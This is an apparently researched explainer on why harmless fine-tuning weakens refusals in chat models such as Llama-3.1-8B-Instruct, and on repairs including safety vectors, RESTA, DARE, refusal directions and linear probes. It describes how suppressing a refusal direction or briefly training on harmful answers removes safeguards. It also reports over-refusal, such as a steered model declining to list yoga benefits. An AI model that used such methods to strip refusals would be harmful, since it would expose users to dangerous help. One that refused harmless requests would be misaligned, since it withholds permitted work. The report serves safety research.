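# Restoring safety after fine-tuning: weight-space safety vectors, model merging and refusal directions

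## What are safety vectors and refusal directions?

Safety vectors and refusal directions are two tools for repairing a language model that has stopped refusing some of the harmful requests it used to refuse. This can happen when developers train a safety-trained model further on their own data, even if the data are harmless. A safety vector is the difference between the weights of a model with safety training and the weights of a similar model without it. A refusal direction is a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it processes a request, and strengthening or weakening that pattern changes whether the model refuses.

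### Weights, activations and safety training

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, mostly in large matrices spread over a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from one request to the next. For each token, the model keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in this Llama model, and each layer updates those numbers by adding its own output to them. Editing the weights changes the network for every future request, while editing the activations changes only the computation in progress.

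Developers first train the network on a huge body of text, then turn it into an assistant. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names the two most common methods for this second stage: instruction tuning, which trains on example requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains toward answers that people prefer. Both can teach refusal along with helpfulness. The result is called an aligned model, which answers ordinary questions and declines harmful ones.

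### A harmless fine-tune that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller dataset. Customers do it to get a particular style or kind of content more reliably, and it takes little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. OpenAI is winding this service down and will restrict self-serve fine-tuning from January 6, 2027. But anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, and companies do. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes how Thomson Reuters began with fairly simple fine-tunes, which improved performance on the tasks the company cared about but made other capabilities worse.

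Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After they fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, it answered the same request with a numbered plan for a heist. When they gave it the same amount of training on GSM8K instead, a set of school-level maths word problems, it still refused.

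The bank robbery request is one example of a broader pattern. The original Llama model complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests in the test set. After fine-tuning on Alpaca or either of two similar instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. After fine-tuning on maths or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. Across the study's eight chat models, 84 of 138 harmless fine-tunes raised compliance by at least ten percentage points. Qi and colleagues had reported the effect three years earlier in Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They illustrated the risk with a school that fine-tunes an aligned model to tutor its pupils and relies on the original safety training without checking that it still works.

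In this report, the aligned model is the safety-trained model before the customer's fine-tuning, and the compromised model is the same model after that fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. An unaligned model either never had safety training or had it deliberately removed so that researchers could compare the model with the aligned one.

### LoRA, low rank and singular values

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a model with billions of them. Most of the customisation that matters here uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains a small addition to it:

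*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as *W*₀, but *B* and *A* together contain far fewer numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts about 131,000, under 1% as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

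The rank of the addition is at most the width of *B*, which is 16 in this example. A rank-one matrix responds to one pattern in its input and outputs one pattern, scaled by how much of the input pattern is present. A rank-16 matrix is a sum of 16 rank-one matrices and can't be written as a sum of fewer. A matrix is "low rank" when its rank is small compared with its size.

Singular value decomposition does the reverse, splitting any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a size, called the singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, their pieces alone add up to nearly the whole matrix. The decomposition is therefore a natural way to check whether a change to a model's weights is spread across many directions or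 concentrated in a few.

Whether the customer used LoRA or full fine-tuning often matters little for the task itself. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, once the settings are right. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions. A repair that picks out directions in the weights could therefore succeed on LoRA fine-tunes and do worse on full ones, or the reverse.

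### From task vectors to safety vectors

The safety vector is a special case of an older idea, which comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), by Ilharco and colleagues. Take a model's weights after fine-tuning on some task and subtract the weights before it:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

The symbol θ stands for all of a model's weights as one list, and τ is the task vector. Ilharco and colleagues showed that task vectors can be added, scaled and subtracted. Adding τ to the original model gives it the skill, and adding the task vectors of two skills gives it both, at least roughly. Scaling τ down or up weakens or strengthens the change, and subtracting τ pushes the model away from the behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic text and then subtracted the task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs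 from 4.8% to 0.8%. The arithmetic requires models with the same architecture, and the method also assumes that they started from the same pre-trained model.

For safety, the subtraction runs between an aligned model and an unaligned counterpart, and the repair adds the result to the compromised model:

*v* = θ(aligned) − θ(unaligned)

θ(repaired) = θ(compromised) + λ*v*

The number λ sets how strongly the safety vector is applied. A simpler way to restore every refusal is to subtract the customer's own task vector from the compromised model, but this returns exactly the aligned model, so the customer loses everything gained from fine-tuning. Adding a safety vector is an attempt to restore the refusals while keeping those gains.

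How well *v* isolates safety depends partly on the unaligned counterpart. If the counterpart is the base model before assistant training, *v* includes the effects of safety training but also changes in instruction-following, tone, formatting and whatever else separates a chat model from a raw text predictor. If it is the aligned model trained to stop refusing, *v* should be narrower, though it still includes any side effects of that training.

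Neural networks are nonlinear, so two weight changes that each help could easily ruin each other when added together. The usual explanation for why adding them works is that the models share a starting point and stay close to it. Near the starting weights θ₀, a small change τ alters the output by roughly τ times the slope of the output at θ₀, and if that held exactly, the effects of several changes would simply add up. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* appeals to the intuition that weight differences are so small that they act in "linear-ish" ways. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that it accounts for only part of the success. Adding eight task vectors raised one CLIP model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, but a strictly linear version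 of the model reached only 57.1% with the same vectors. They argued that the method needs different directions in the weights to affect different inputs, a property they called weight disentanglement. In CLIP, this property held near the starting weights and broke down as they scaled the vectors up. A shared starting point also keeps the parts of the networks lined up. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that separately trained networks can order their internal units differently, so that adding their weights mixes unrelated features.

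Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's answers to harmful requests, so training on one kind of input can affect behavior on another. Adding a safety vector could similarly change the model's behavior on the customer's task.

### The refusal direction and its causal test

A refusal direction lives in the activations and is much smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it is a list of 4,096 numbers, against eight billion for a safety vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it by running a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting:

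*r* = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Both means come from the same layer and the same token position. Arditi and colleagues tried only positions after the user's words, among the fixed markers that a chat format places before the model's answer. Each pairing of layer and position gives one candidate direction. They tested each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else. This selection is needed because a difference of means reflects anything that distinguishes the two groups (topic, tone, even length), and most of those differences may have no influence on refusal.

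They then tested the chosen direction on 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed the direction while a model ran, it largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs is called activation steering. It gives causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, whereas a correlation would show only that the two occur together.

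The word "single" in the title is a bit stronger than the field now accepts. Cao and colleagues cite later work that found several directions, forming a cone, that each influence refusal. All 13 models were also intact aligned models, so the same direction may not control refusal in a model that fine-tuning has altered.

### How researchers score refusals

The oldest way to count refusals is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little compute, but it works poorly for fine-tuned models because their phrasing has often changed. One of the compromised models in the study by Cao and colleagues, asked how to culture antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, replied that doing so "is not recommended". A person would call that a refusal, but a search for stock apologies would miss it. Keyword matching also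 wrongly counts an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps anyway.

Trained classifiers label a response by its content rather than by keywords. Arditi and colleagues paired keyword matching with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The pairing is sensible because a harm classifier alone would presumably label gibberish as safe, and a botched repair can produce gibberish.

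The most flexible method is to instruct a general-purpose language model to judge each answer. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Cao and colleagues had two judge models sort answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. The judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases for LoRA fine-tunes and 93.3% for full fine-tunes, but there were no human labels to check either judge against. Most such set-ups measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, which papers also call the attack success rate or unsafety score.

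These scores can rarely be compared across papers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a harmfulness score of 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on Dolly, an instruction dataset that Cao and colleagues also used. That score is an average grade for how harmful the answers were, whereas Cao and colleagues' figures of 34% to 59% are shares of requests answered. The test requests and training settings also differ, so the 0.30 doesn't show that the damage was milder.

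A model that refuses everything gets the best possible score on harmful compliance, which is zero, and the yoga example shows how easily adding a refusal direction too strongly can produce such a model. A fair test of a repair therefore also counts false refusals, the harmless requests that the model turns down. Ordinary questions are too easy for this test, so XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, and OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests written to look harmful.

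Average refusal rates can hide differences between models. Cao and colleagues note that a network whose activations no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones can have the same refusal rate as one whose activations still separate them but which refuses less. Two repairs can also have the same refusal rate but restore refusals on different requests. Suppose an aligned model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, its compromised version answers 40 of them, and a safety vector and a refusal direction each reduce that to 20. Each repair has recovered 20 requests, meaning ones that the aligned model refused, the compromised model answered and the repaired model refuses again. The two sets of 20 could be identical or have no requests in common. If they are identical, the repairs may work through the same mechanism, and using both would gain little. If they barely overlap, each repair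 recovers requests that the other misses.

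## What changes inside a model when fine-tuning weakens its refusals?

When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, it may erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations, or it may keep that difference but make it lead to refusal less often. A repair has to teach the distinction again if it is gone, but only has to reconnect it to refusal if it survives. Qi and colleagues named forgetting as a possible cause of weakened refusals in 2023 but didn't test it.

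### Reading harmfulness with a frozen probe

Cao and colleagues, whose November 2026 study includes the bank robbery example, used linear probes to try to tell these cases apart. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation at one layer and one token by a coefficient, then adds the results into a single score. Here, the score is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer of eight aligned chat models, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and kept another 288 of each for measurement.

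They then froze the probes' coefficients and applied the probes to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. Freezing the coefficients tests whether the distinction is still where it was in the aligned model. A probe refitted on each fine-tuned model might instead detect the distinction in a new arrangement that the rest of the network doesn't use.

The study measured activations at two tokens. One is the last token of the request, where the network has processed everything the user asked. The other is the last token of the chat template (the fixed markers that follow the request), where the network computes the first word of its answer. Earlier work on aligned models had linked activations at the end of the request to whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the template to whether the model will refuse.

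To compare the scores, Cao and colleagues used two measures. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. AUROC ignores how far apart the two groups are, so the researchers also computed the separation:

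*d*′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much scores vary within each group. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and *d*′ falls from 10 to 4 after fine-tuning. AUROC falls only from 1.000 to about 0.998, although the groups are now less than half as far apart. Dividing the new *d*′ by the old one gives the share of the separation that the fine-tuned model retains, here 0.4. For each model, the study reports the median share across most layers in the second half of the network.

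### The distinction survives the request and shrinks before the answer

At the end of the request, fine-tuning barely weakened the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In all 138 models, the frozen probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9987, and the separation was 0.97 to 1.13 times the original. This includes a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the models with weakened refusals, the activations had typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but this did not bring the two groups together along the probe's direction.

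At the end of the template, models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least ten percentage points kept a median of 0.38 of the separation, compared with 0.87 for the models that still refused. The table lists these medians and three checks.

| Share of the aligned model's separation retained (median) | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
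| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness probe fitted anew on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen harmfulness probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The length probe serves as a control. Every fine-tune trains the model on answers, and the model predicts the first word of each answer at the end of the template, so some disruption is expected there whatever the data. The length probe shows such disruption even where refusals held up. Separation on the harmfulness probe tracks refusals much more closely. Within each of the eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusals retained less separation than every fine-tune that didn't, and across all 138 fine-tunes the rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance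 and the retained separation was −0.87. The newly fitted probe recovers part of the loss, so some of the information has been rearranged and some is harder to read with any linear probe.

At the end of the template, harmful requests drift toward the harmless side, while harmless requests stay where they were. With the cut-off that worked for the aligned model, the probe misses a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals, but it never flags a harmless one. It still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

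Cao and colleagues also computed the refusal direction on each aligned model and kept it fixed, as with a probe. At the end of the template, the direction retained 0.43 of its separation where refusals had weakened and 0.88 where they hadn't. A direction computed the same way at the end of the request retained 1.01 of its separation in both groups.

### Which requests get through

The drift is largest for the harmful requests that a model goes on to answer. Cao and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the end of the template, the harmful requests that compromised models answered had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95.

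The aligned model's scores give little indication of which requests it will answer after fine-tuning. When the researchers used the fine-tuned model's scores at the end of the template to tell answered requests from refused ones, the median AUROC for each model ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. With the aligned model's scores for the same requests, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. These results give little support to the idea that the newly answered requests were ones the aligned model only just refused. So it is hard to predict which requests a particular fine-tune will expose, or to aim a repair at them.

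A low score makes an answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, as three requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrate. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The score for a request about stealing personal information went from 0.97 to 0.99, and the model refused. The score for a question about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still refused.

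### How far the probe evidence goes

The probes' near-perfect scores at the end of the request partly reflect the choice of test data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe can pick up differences in style as well as in harm. Matching requests by length didn't change the result, but the probes scored lower on requests from sources not used to train them, even in the aligned models. AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 with ordinary harmless requests and 0.67 to 0.93 with requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. On these unfamiliar sources, the models with weakened refusals kept 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request, far more than the 0.46 they kept at the end of the template.

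A probe also shows only what someone could read from the activations, which may differ from what the network uses. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token. The timing suggests that the loss of separation at the end of the template may contribute to weaker refusals. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, this separation had already dropped to 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. But the same weight updates could be changing both the separation and the behaviour, with the behaviour changing later because an answer flips only once the balance between refusing and complying has shifted far enough.

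Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned aligned models on as few as 100 harmless examples, which raised compliance with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which next words they already favour. In the aligned model, words that begin a refusal overtook words that begin a helpful answer in the late layers. In the compromised model, the refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but the helpful words rose earlier and higher and stayed ahead.

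To test causation, Guo and colleagues copied activations between the aligned and compromised models, one layer at a time, while both processed the same request. Copying at the final layer had the largest effect on whether the model chose refusal words. They also report that a fixed refusal-style prefix cut harmful compliance by 50% without changing the weights. A fixed prefix carries no information about which requests are harmful, so the result is consistent with the model still having that information. But the prefix might also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the argument needs a control that tests for this.

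The two studies locate the damage in different places. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers, partly because of sharpness, a measure of how strongly small weight changes can affect the probability of a given answer. After fine-tuning, the sharpness for refusals in one of the last layer's matrices rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. In the frozen-probe study, the models with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The copying experiment doesn't settle this, because activations copied in after the last layer include the effects of all earlier layers and almost completely determine the next word. Copying them would almost certainly have a large effect wherever the damage began.

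### Drift of the refusal direction

Researchers can keep the aligned model's refusal direction fixed and measure how far apart requests are along it. They can also recompute the direction after fine-tuning and measure how far it has turned, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this angle while training Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models for ten epochs (passes through the data) on a mix of reasoning problems and Alpaca. The direction drifted in all three models. It moved fastest early on and had already changed sharply after one epoch. The drift was strong in the deeper layers.

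To test whether the drift causes the damage, they added a penalty to the training objective. Their method, ProCon, measures how far the activations for each word of a training answer extend along the original refusal direction, and penalises any change from the starting value:

training loss = ordinary loss + α × (total change along the original refusal direction)

A small penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) limited the drift and reduced harmful compliance. On Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 6.1% to 61.2%, and the penalty lowered it to 28.8% with no loss on the reasoning task. The penalty helped much less on Llama-3, lowering the rate only from 71.3% to 62.7%. Larger values of α improved safety further but interfered with learning the task. Du and colleagues therefore applied a strong penalty only in the early epochs, when the drift is fastest, and then trained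 normally. This reduced the rates to 20.5% on Llama-2 and 37.9% on Llama-3. Adding 1,000 safety examples reduced them to 12.9% and 9.2%.

ProCon also gives some evidence about which layers are damaged. When Du and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last layer of Llama-2, attack success fell to 48.3%, compared with 28.8% when they penalised all layers. Llama-3 and Qwen2 showed the same pattern. This fits better with a change that builds up from the middle of the network than with a fault in the last layers alone.

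It is less clear that the turning of the direction causes the harm. The penalty restrains all movement along the original direction, so it would also keep harmful requests from shifting toward the harmless side, which is the change the frozen probes detected. The success rates also come from keyword matching, and the study doesn't report false refusals.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) replaces the single direction with a small set of directions, called a refusal cone, and tracks changes during the training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over one run, the strength of harmful requests' activations along the original cone's directions fell from 1.00 to 0.68, while a measure of how far the cone had moved rose from 0 to 0.31. Attack success rose from 7% to 41%. The weaker activations and the shift in the cone match both the frozen-probe result and the drift that Du and colleagues saw.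 However, most of this analysis concerns models trained on ten harmful examples, and the paper doesn't name the training data for this run, so it is weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning.

Like ProCon, RefusalGuard works during training. It keeps the weights frozen, trains small edits to the activations, and penalises the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions. After harmless training on the GSM8K maths problems, attack success on three test sets was 3.5% to 5.0% with RefusalGuard, compared with 34% to 39% for ordinary LoRA. Accuracy on the maths fell from 81.0% to 79.3%.

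Those LoRA figures conflict with the results of Cao and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same Llama model on GSM8K with LoRA and found 0.3% harmful compliance. The two studies also disagree about medical questions. Training length might matter, since the runs in the frozen-probe study stopped at 1,600 examples. Du and colleagues also found that training on GSM8K for ten epochs seriously damaged Llama-2, but they tested mostly with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), which may expose damage that direct requests don't. Nobody has yet run the comparison that would resolve the disagreement.

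One of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's measures supports the idea that a model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning weakens its refusals. They scored whether each answer showed awareness that the request was harmful. After LoRA training on GSM8K, the Llama model refused only 61% to 66% of harmful requests, but its awareness scores stayed around 0.93 out of 1. Presumably, some answers acknowledged the danger and helped anyway.

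### A direction can turn without making the model less safe

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that models that stay closer to the original refusal direction don't always comply less with harmful requests. We would expect them to comply less if turning of the direction caused the loss of refusals. The study fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Some runs also included 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers.

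The model trained on these examples in two ways. In one, it trained directly on the written responses. In the other, called distillation, it trained to match the probabilities the original model would have given each word. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: similarity to original direction | Mistral: harmful compliance | Llama: similarity to original direction | Llama: harmful compliance |
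| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and written responses | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

Training on the tasks alone and training with written responses rotated Mistral's refusal direction by nearly the same amount, yet one model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%. Distillation left the direction almost unchanged and preserved most of the original Mistral's willingness to help with harmful requests. The direction's length, which reflects the gap between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, didn't distinguish the models either, because it shrank in both the task-only and the written-response runs.

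Compliance was low after training on written responses, but Mistral's false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 13.0% to 66.4%, so part of its safety came from a readiness to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

This does not flatly contradict ProCon. Training on written refusals teaches the model to refuse again, and can presumably create a new mechanism for refusal while the old refusal direction drifts. In runs without written refusals, a larger rotation of that direction was associated with more harmful compliance in both models. Drift can therefore be a warning sign after ordinary fine-tuning, but restoring the original angle is a doubtful goal for a repair.

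Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also computed a new direction for each fine-tuned model and erased it from the activations. In the original Llama model, this removed 69% of refusals on 60 harmful requests. It removed 65% after task-only training but only 6% after training on written responses, though the researchers tested only one layer, and another layer or direction might account for the remaining refusals. After task-only training, Mistral refused only 15% of the requests, and erasing its new direction didn't lower that rate. This is a bigger problem than the Llama results for anyone hoping to extract a refusal direction from a compromised model.

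### What a repair would have to restore

If compromised models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a repair should only need to restore the link between that distinction and the first words of the answer, without teaching the models again which requests are harmful. A fairly small change to the weights or activations might be enough.

The pattern of drift also suggests that a repair would work best if it pushed harmful requests further toward refusal than harmless ones. On the frozen-probe study's scale, harmless requests sit at 0 and the harmful requests that get answered sit at 0.39. Adding enough of the refusal direction to raise every request by 0.6 would bring the answered harmful requests back to about 1, but it would also lift harmless requests to 0.6, roughly where the harmful requests that compromised models still refuse now sit. The gap between the groups would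 be as narrow as before, and false refusals would probably increase. A safety vector could in principle move harmful requests further, because the effect of a weight change depends on the input. A refusal direction would need something to control when to apply it, and the reading at the end of the request is an obvious candidate.

That reading isn't yet reliable enough to trigger refusals. With the cut-off from the original test data, the aligned models' probes at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, so a repair that relied on them would miss about half or more. Cao and colleagues also leave open whether the surviving distinction can be used to restore refusals. If the network never relied on the pattern that the probe reads, a repair would have to build a new link from that pattern to refusal.

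## How does adding a safety vector restore refusals?

The simplest way to repair a compromised model's weights is to add a safety vector. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024) describes this method and names it RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". RESTA adds a number to each weight without training the compromised model any further. A single safety vector can serve every fine-tuned version of the same aligned model.

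### The derivation of RESTA

RESTA starts from an assumption about the customer's task vector, which Bhardwaj and colleagues treat as a useful shift toward the task minus some amount of the safety vector *v*:

θ(compromised) − θ(aligned) = *t* − λ*v*

Here *t* is the shift the customer wanted, and λ is a positive number for how much safety the fine-tuning removed. (The strength of the repair, written λ in the earlier formula for safety vectors, is γ from here on.) The ideal model would have the useful shift and nothing else, so its weights would be θ(aligned) + *t*. Adding γ times the safety vector to the compromised model gives:

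θ(repaired) = θ(compromised) + γ*v* = θ(ideal) − (λ − γ)*v*

If γ equals λ, the repair is exact. If γ is smaller, some of the damage remains. If γ is larger, the repair overshoots, and the model might start refusing harmless requests.

Suppose a model has two weights, one for the customer's task and one for refusal. The aligned model is (1, 1) and the unaligned model is (1, 0), so the safety vector is (0, 1). Fine-tuning produces a compromised model at (3, 0.4). The task weight has risen by 2, which the customer wanted, but the refusal weight has fallen by 0.6, so λ is 0.6. Adding half the safety vector gives (3, 0.9), 0.1 short of the ideal (3, 1). Adding all of it gives (3, 1.4), which overshoots the ideal by 0.4.

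In the example, each weight affects either the task or refusal. In a real model, the same weights can affect both, and the equation can't separate the two effects. Any task vector can be written as *t* − λ*v* for any λ, because *t* is simply whatever is left over. If the customer's task had needed the second weight to fall to 0.4, λ would be zero and adding the safety vector would only harm the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't estimate λ for any of their models and used γ = 0.5 for all of them. The algebra also describes weights, and a model's behaviour needn't change in proportion to them. The derivation therefore explains what RESTA is meant to do, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

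### Estimating the safety vector

Subtracting the base model from the aligned model would give a poor safety vector, because common alignment methods train for helpfulness and harmlessness together. In the two-weight example, a base model at (0, 0) would give a safety vector of (1, 1). Adding half of this vector to the compromised model gives (3.5, 0.9). The refusal weight recovers as before, but the task weight also rises by 0.5.

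Bhardwaj and colleagues instead subtracted an unaligned copy, which they made by briefly fine-tuning the aligned model on a small set of harmful questions paired with compliant answers. Two of them had found earlier that such training removes safety but leaves helpfulness and general ability largely intact.

### Dropping and rescaling with DARE

RESTA has an optional step called DARE ("drop and rescale"), from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023). DARE sets each entry of the customer's task vector to zero with probability *p* and divides the surviving entries by 1 − *p*, which keeps each entry's expected value the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues used *p* = 0.3, so about 30% of the entries become zero and the rest are multiplied by about 1.43.

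A model can tolerate this random dropping and rescaling because each output of a layer adds up contributions from thousands of weights, so the random losses and gains largely cancel. In the experiments of *Language Models are Super Mario*, DARE removed 90% of the update, and each layer's token representations still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the untouched model. Dropping entries without rescaling usually gave worse task results, and the gap widened as the dropped share grew. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that the dropping needn't be random across the entries themselves, as long as it is random across the products of each entry and its gradient, which approximate how much each entry affects the model's error.

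It is less clear why DARE should help with safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that zeroing some of the entries that push against safety strengthens the safety vector's effect, though they acknowledge that rescaling may cancel this benefit. The derivation implies no benefit on average, because rescaling preserves the unsafe part of the update along with the useful part. In the two-weight example, the refusal weight would return to 1 with probability 0.3 and fall to about 0.14 with probability 0.7, so its average would be 0.4, the same as its value before DARE.

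### Results on Llama-2

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it separately on five harmless datasets: Alpaca in English, Chinese and Hindi, a set of coding exercises, and the GSM8K maths problems. They did this once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and computed a separate safety vector for each method.

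The RESTA paper measures harmful compliance with CATQA, a new set of 550 harmful questions, 50 in each of 11 categories. The categories, such as malware and fraud, come from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. The paper also uses about 200 questions from each of three existing test sets. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows averages over the five fine-tuning datasets, for RESTA without DARE.

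| Harmful compliance (%) | Aligned model | LoRA, compromised | LoRA, repaired | Full fine-tuning, compromised | Full fine-tuning, repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CATQA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 | 22.16 | 4.68 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.53 | 18.21 | 5.85 | 10.60 | 1.54 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.51 | 29.74 | 10.28 | 16.49 | 3.57 |
| DangerousQA | 1.51 | 7.83 | 2.46 | 5.69 | 0.75 |

Four of the full fine-tuning averages, those on AdversarialQA and DangerousQA, are recalculated from the paper's results for each dataset. The printed averages match those results only if the Hindi model is counted twice and the code model is left out. The version published at the ACL conference has the same error.

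On CATQA, RESTA closed 65% of the safety gap between the compromised and aligned models after LoRA and 87% after full fine-tuning. The LoRA model trained on code remained the least safe. Its harmful compliance fell from 46.39% to 20.93%, still almost ten times the aligned model's rate. Half strength (γ = 0.5) may have been too weak for the LoRA models. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for a model trained on Chinese Alpaca, its safety approached that of the original Llama-2 as γ neared 1, and its task score barely changed.

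DARE alone, without a safety vector, lowered average harmful compliance on CATQA only slightly, from 33.57% to 31.50% after LoRA and from 22.16% to 22.02% after full fine-tuning. This result is a rough control for RESTA. It suggests that randomly disturbing the weights doesn't restore refusals and that the direction of the safety vector matters. A stricter control would add a random vector of the same size as the safety vector.

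The paper reports that average harmful compliance on the three existing test sets fell from 18.59% to 5.14% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.16% to 1.55% after full fine-tuning. These headline figures are slightly flattering. The 5.14% is for RESTA with DARE, which did better on all three test sets than RESTA alone, whose average was 6.20%. The 1.55% combines results from RESTA alone on two test sets with RESTA plus DARE on AdversarialQA, so neither variant achieved it. When the averages for full fine-tuning are recalculated, harmful compliance falls from 10.93% to 1.95% with RESTA alone and to 2.35% with DARE added. The proportional reduction is about the same as the reported one, so the main finding holds, but there is no sign that DARE helps after full fine-tuning.

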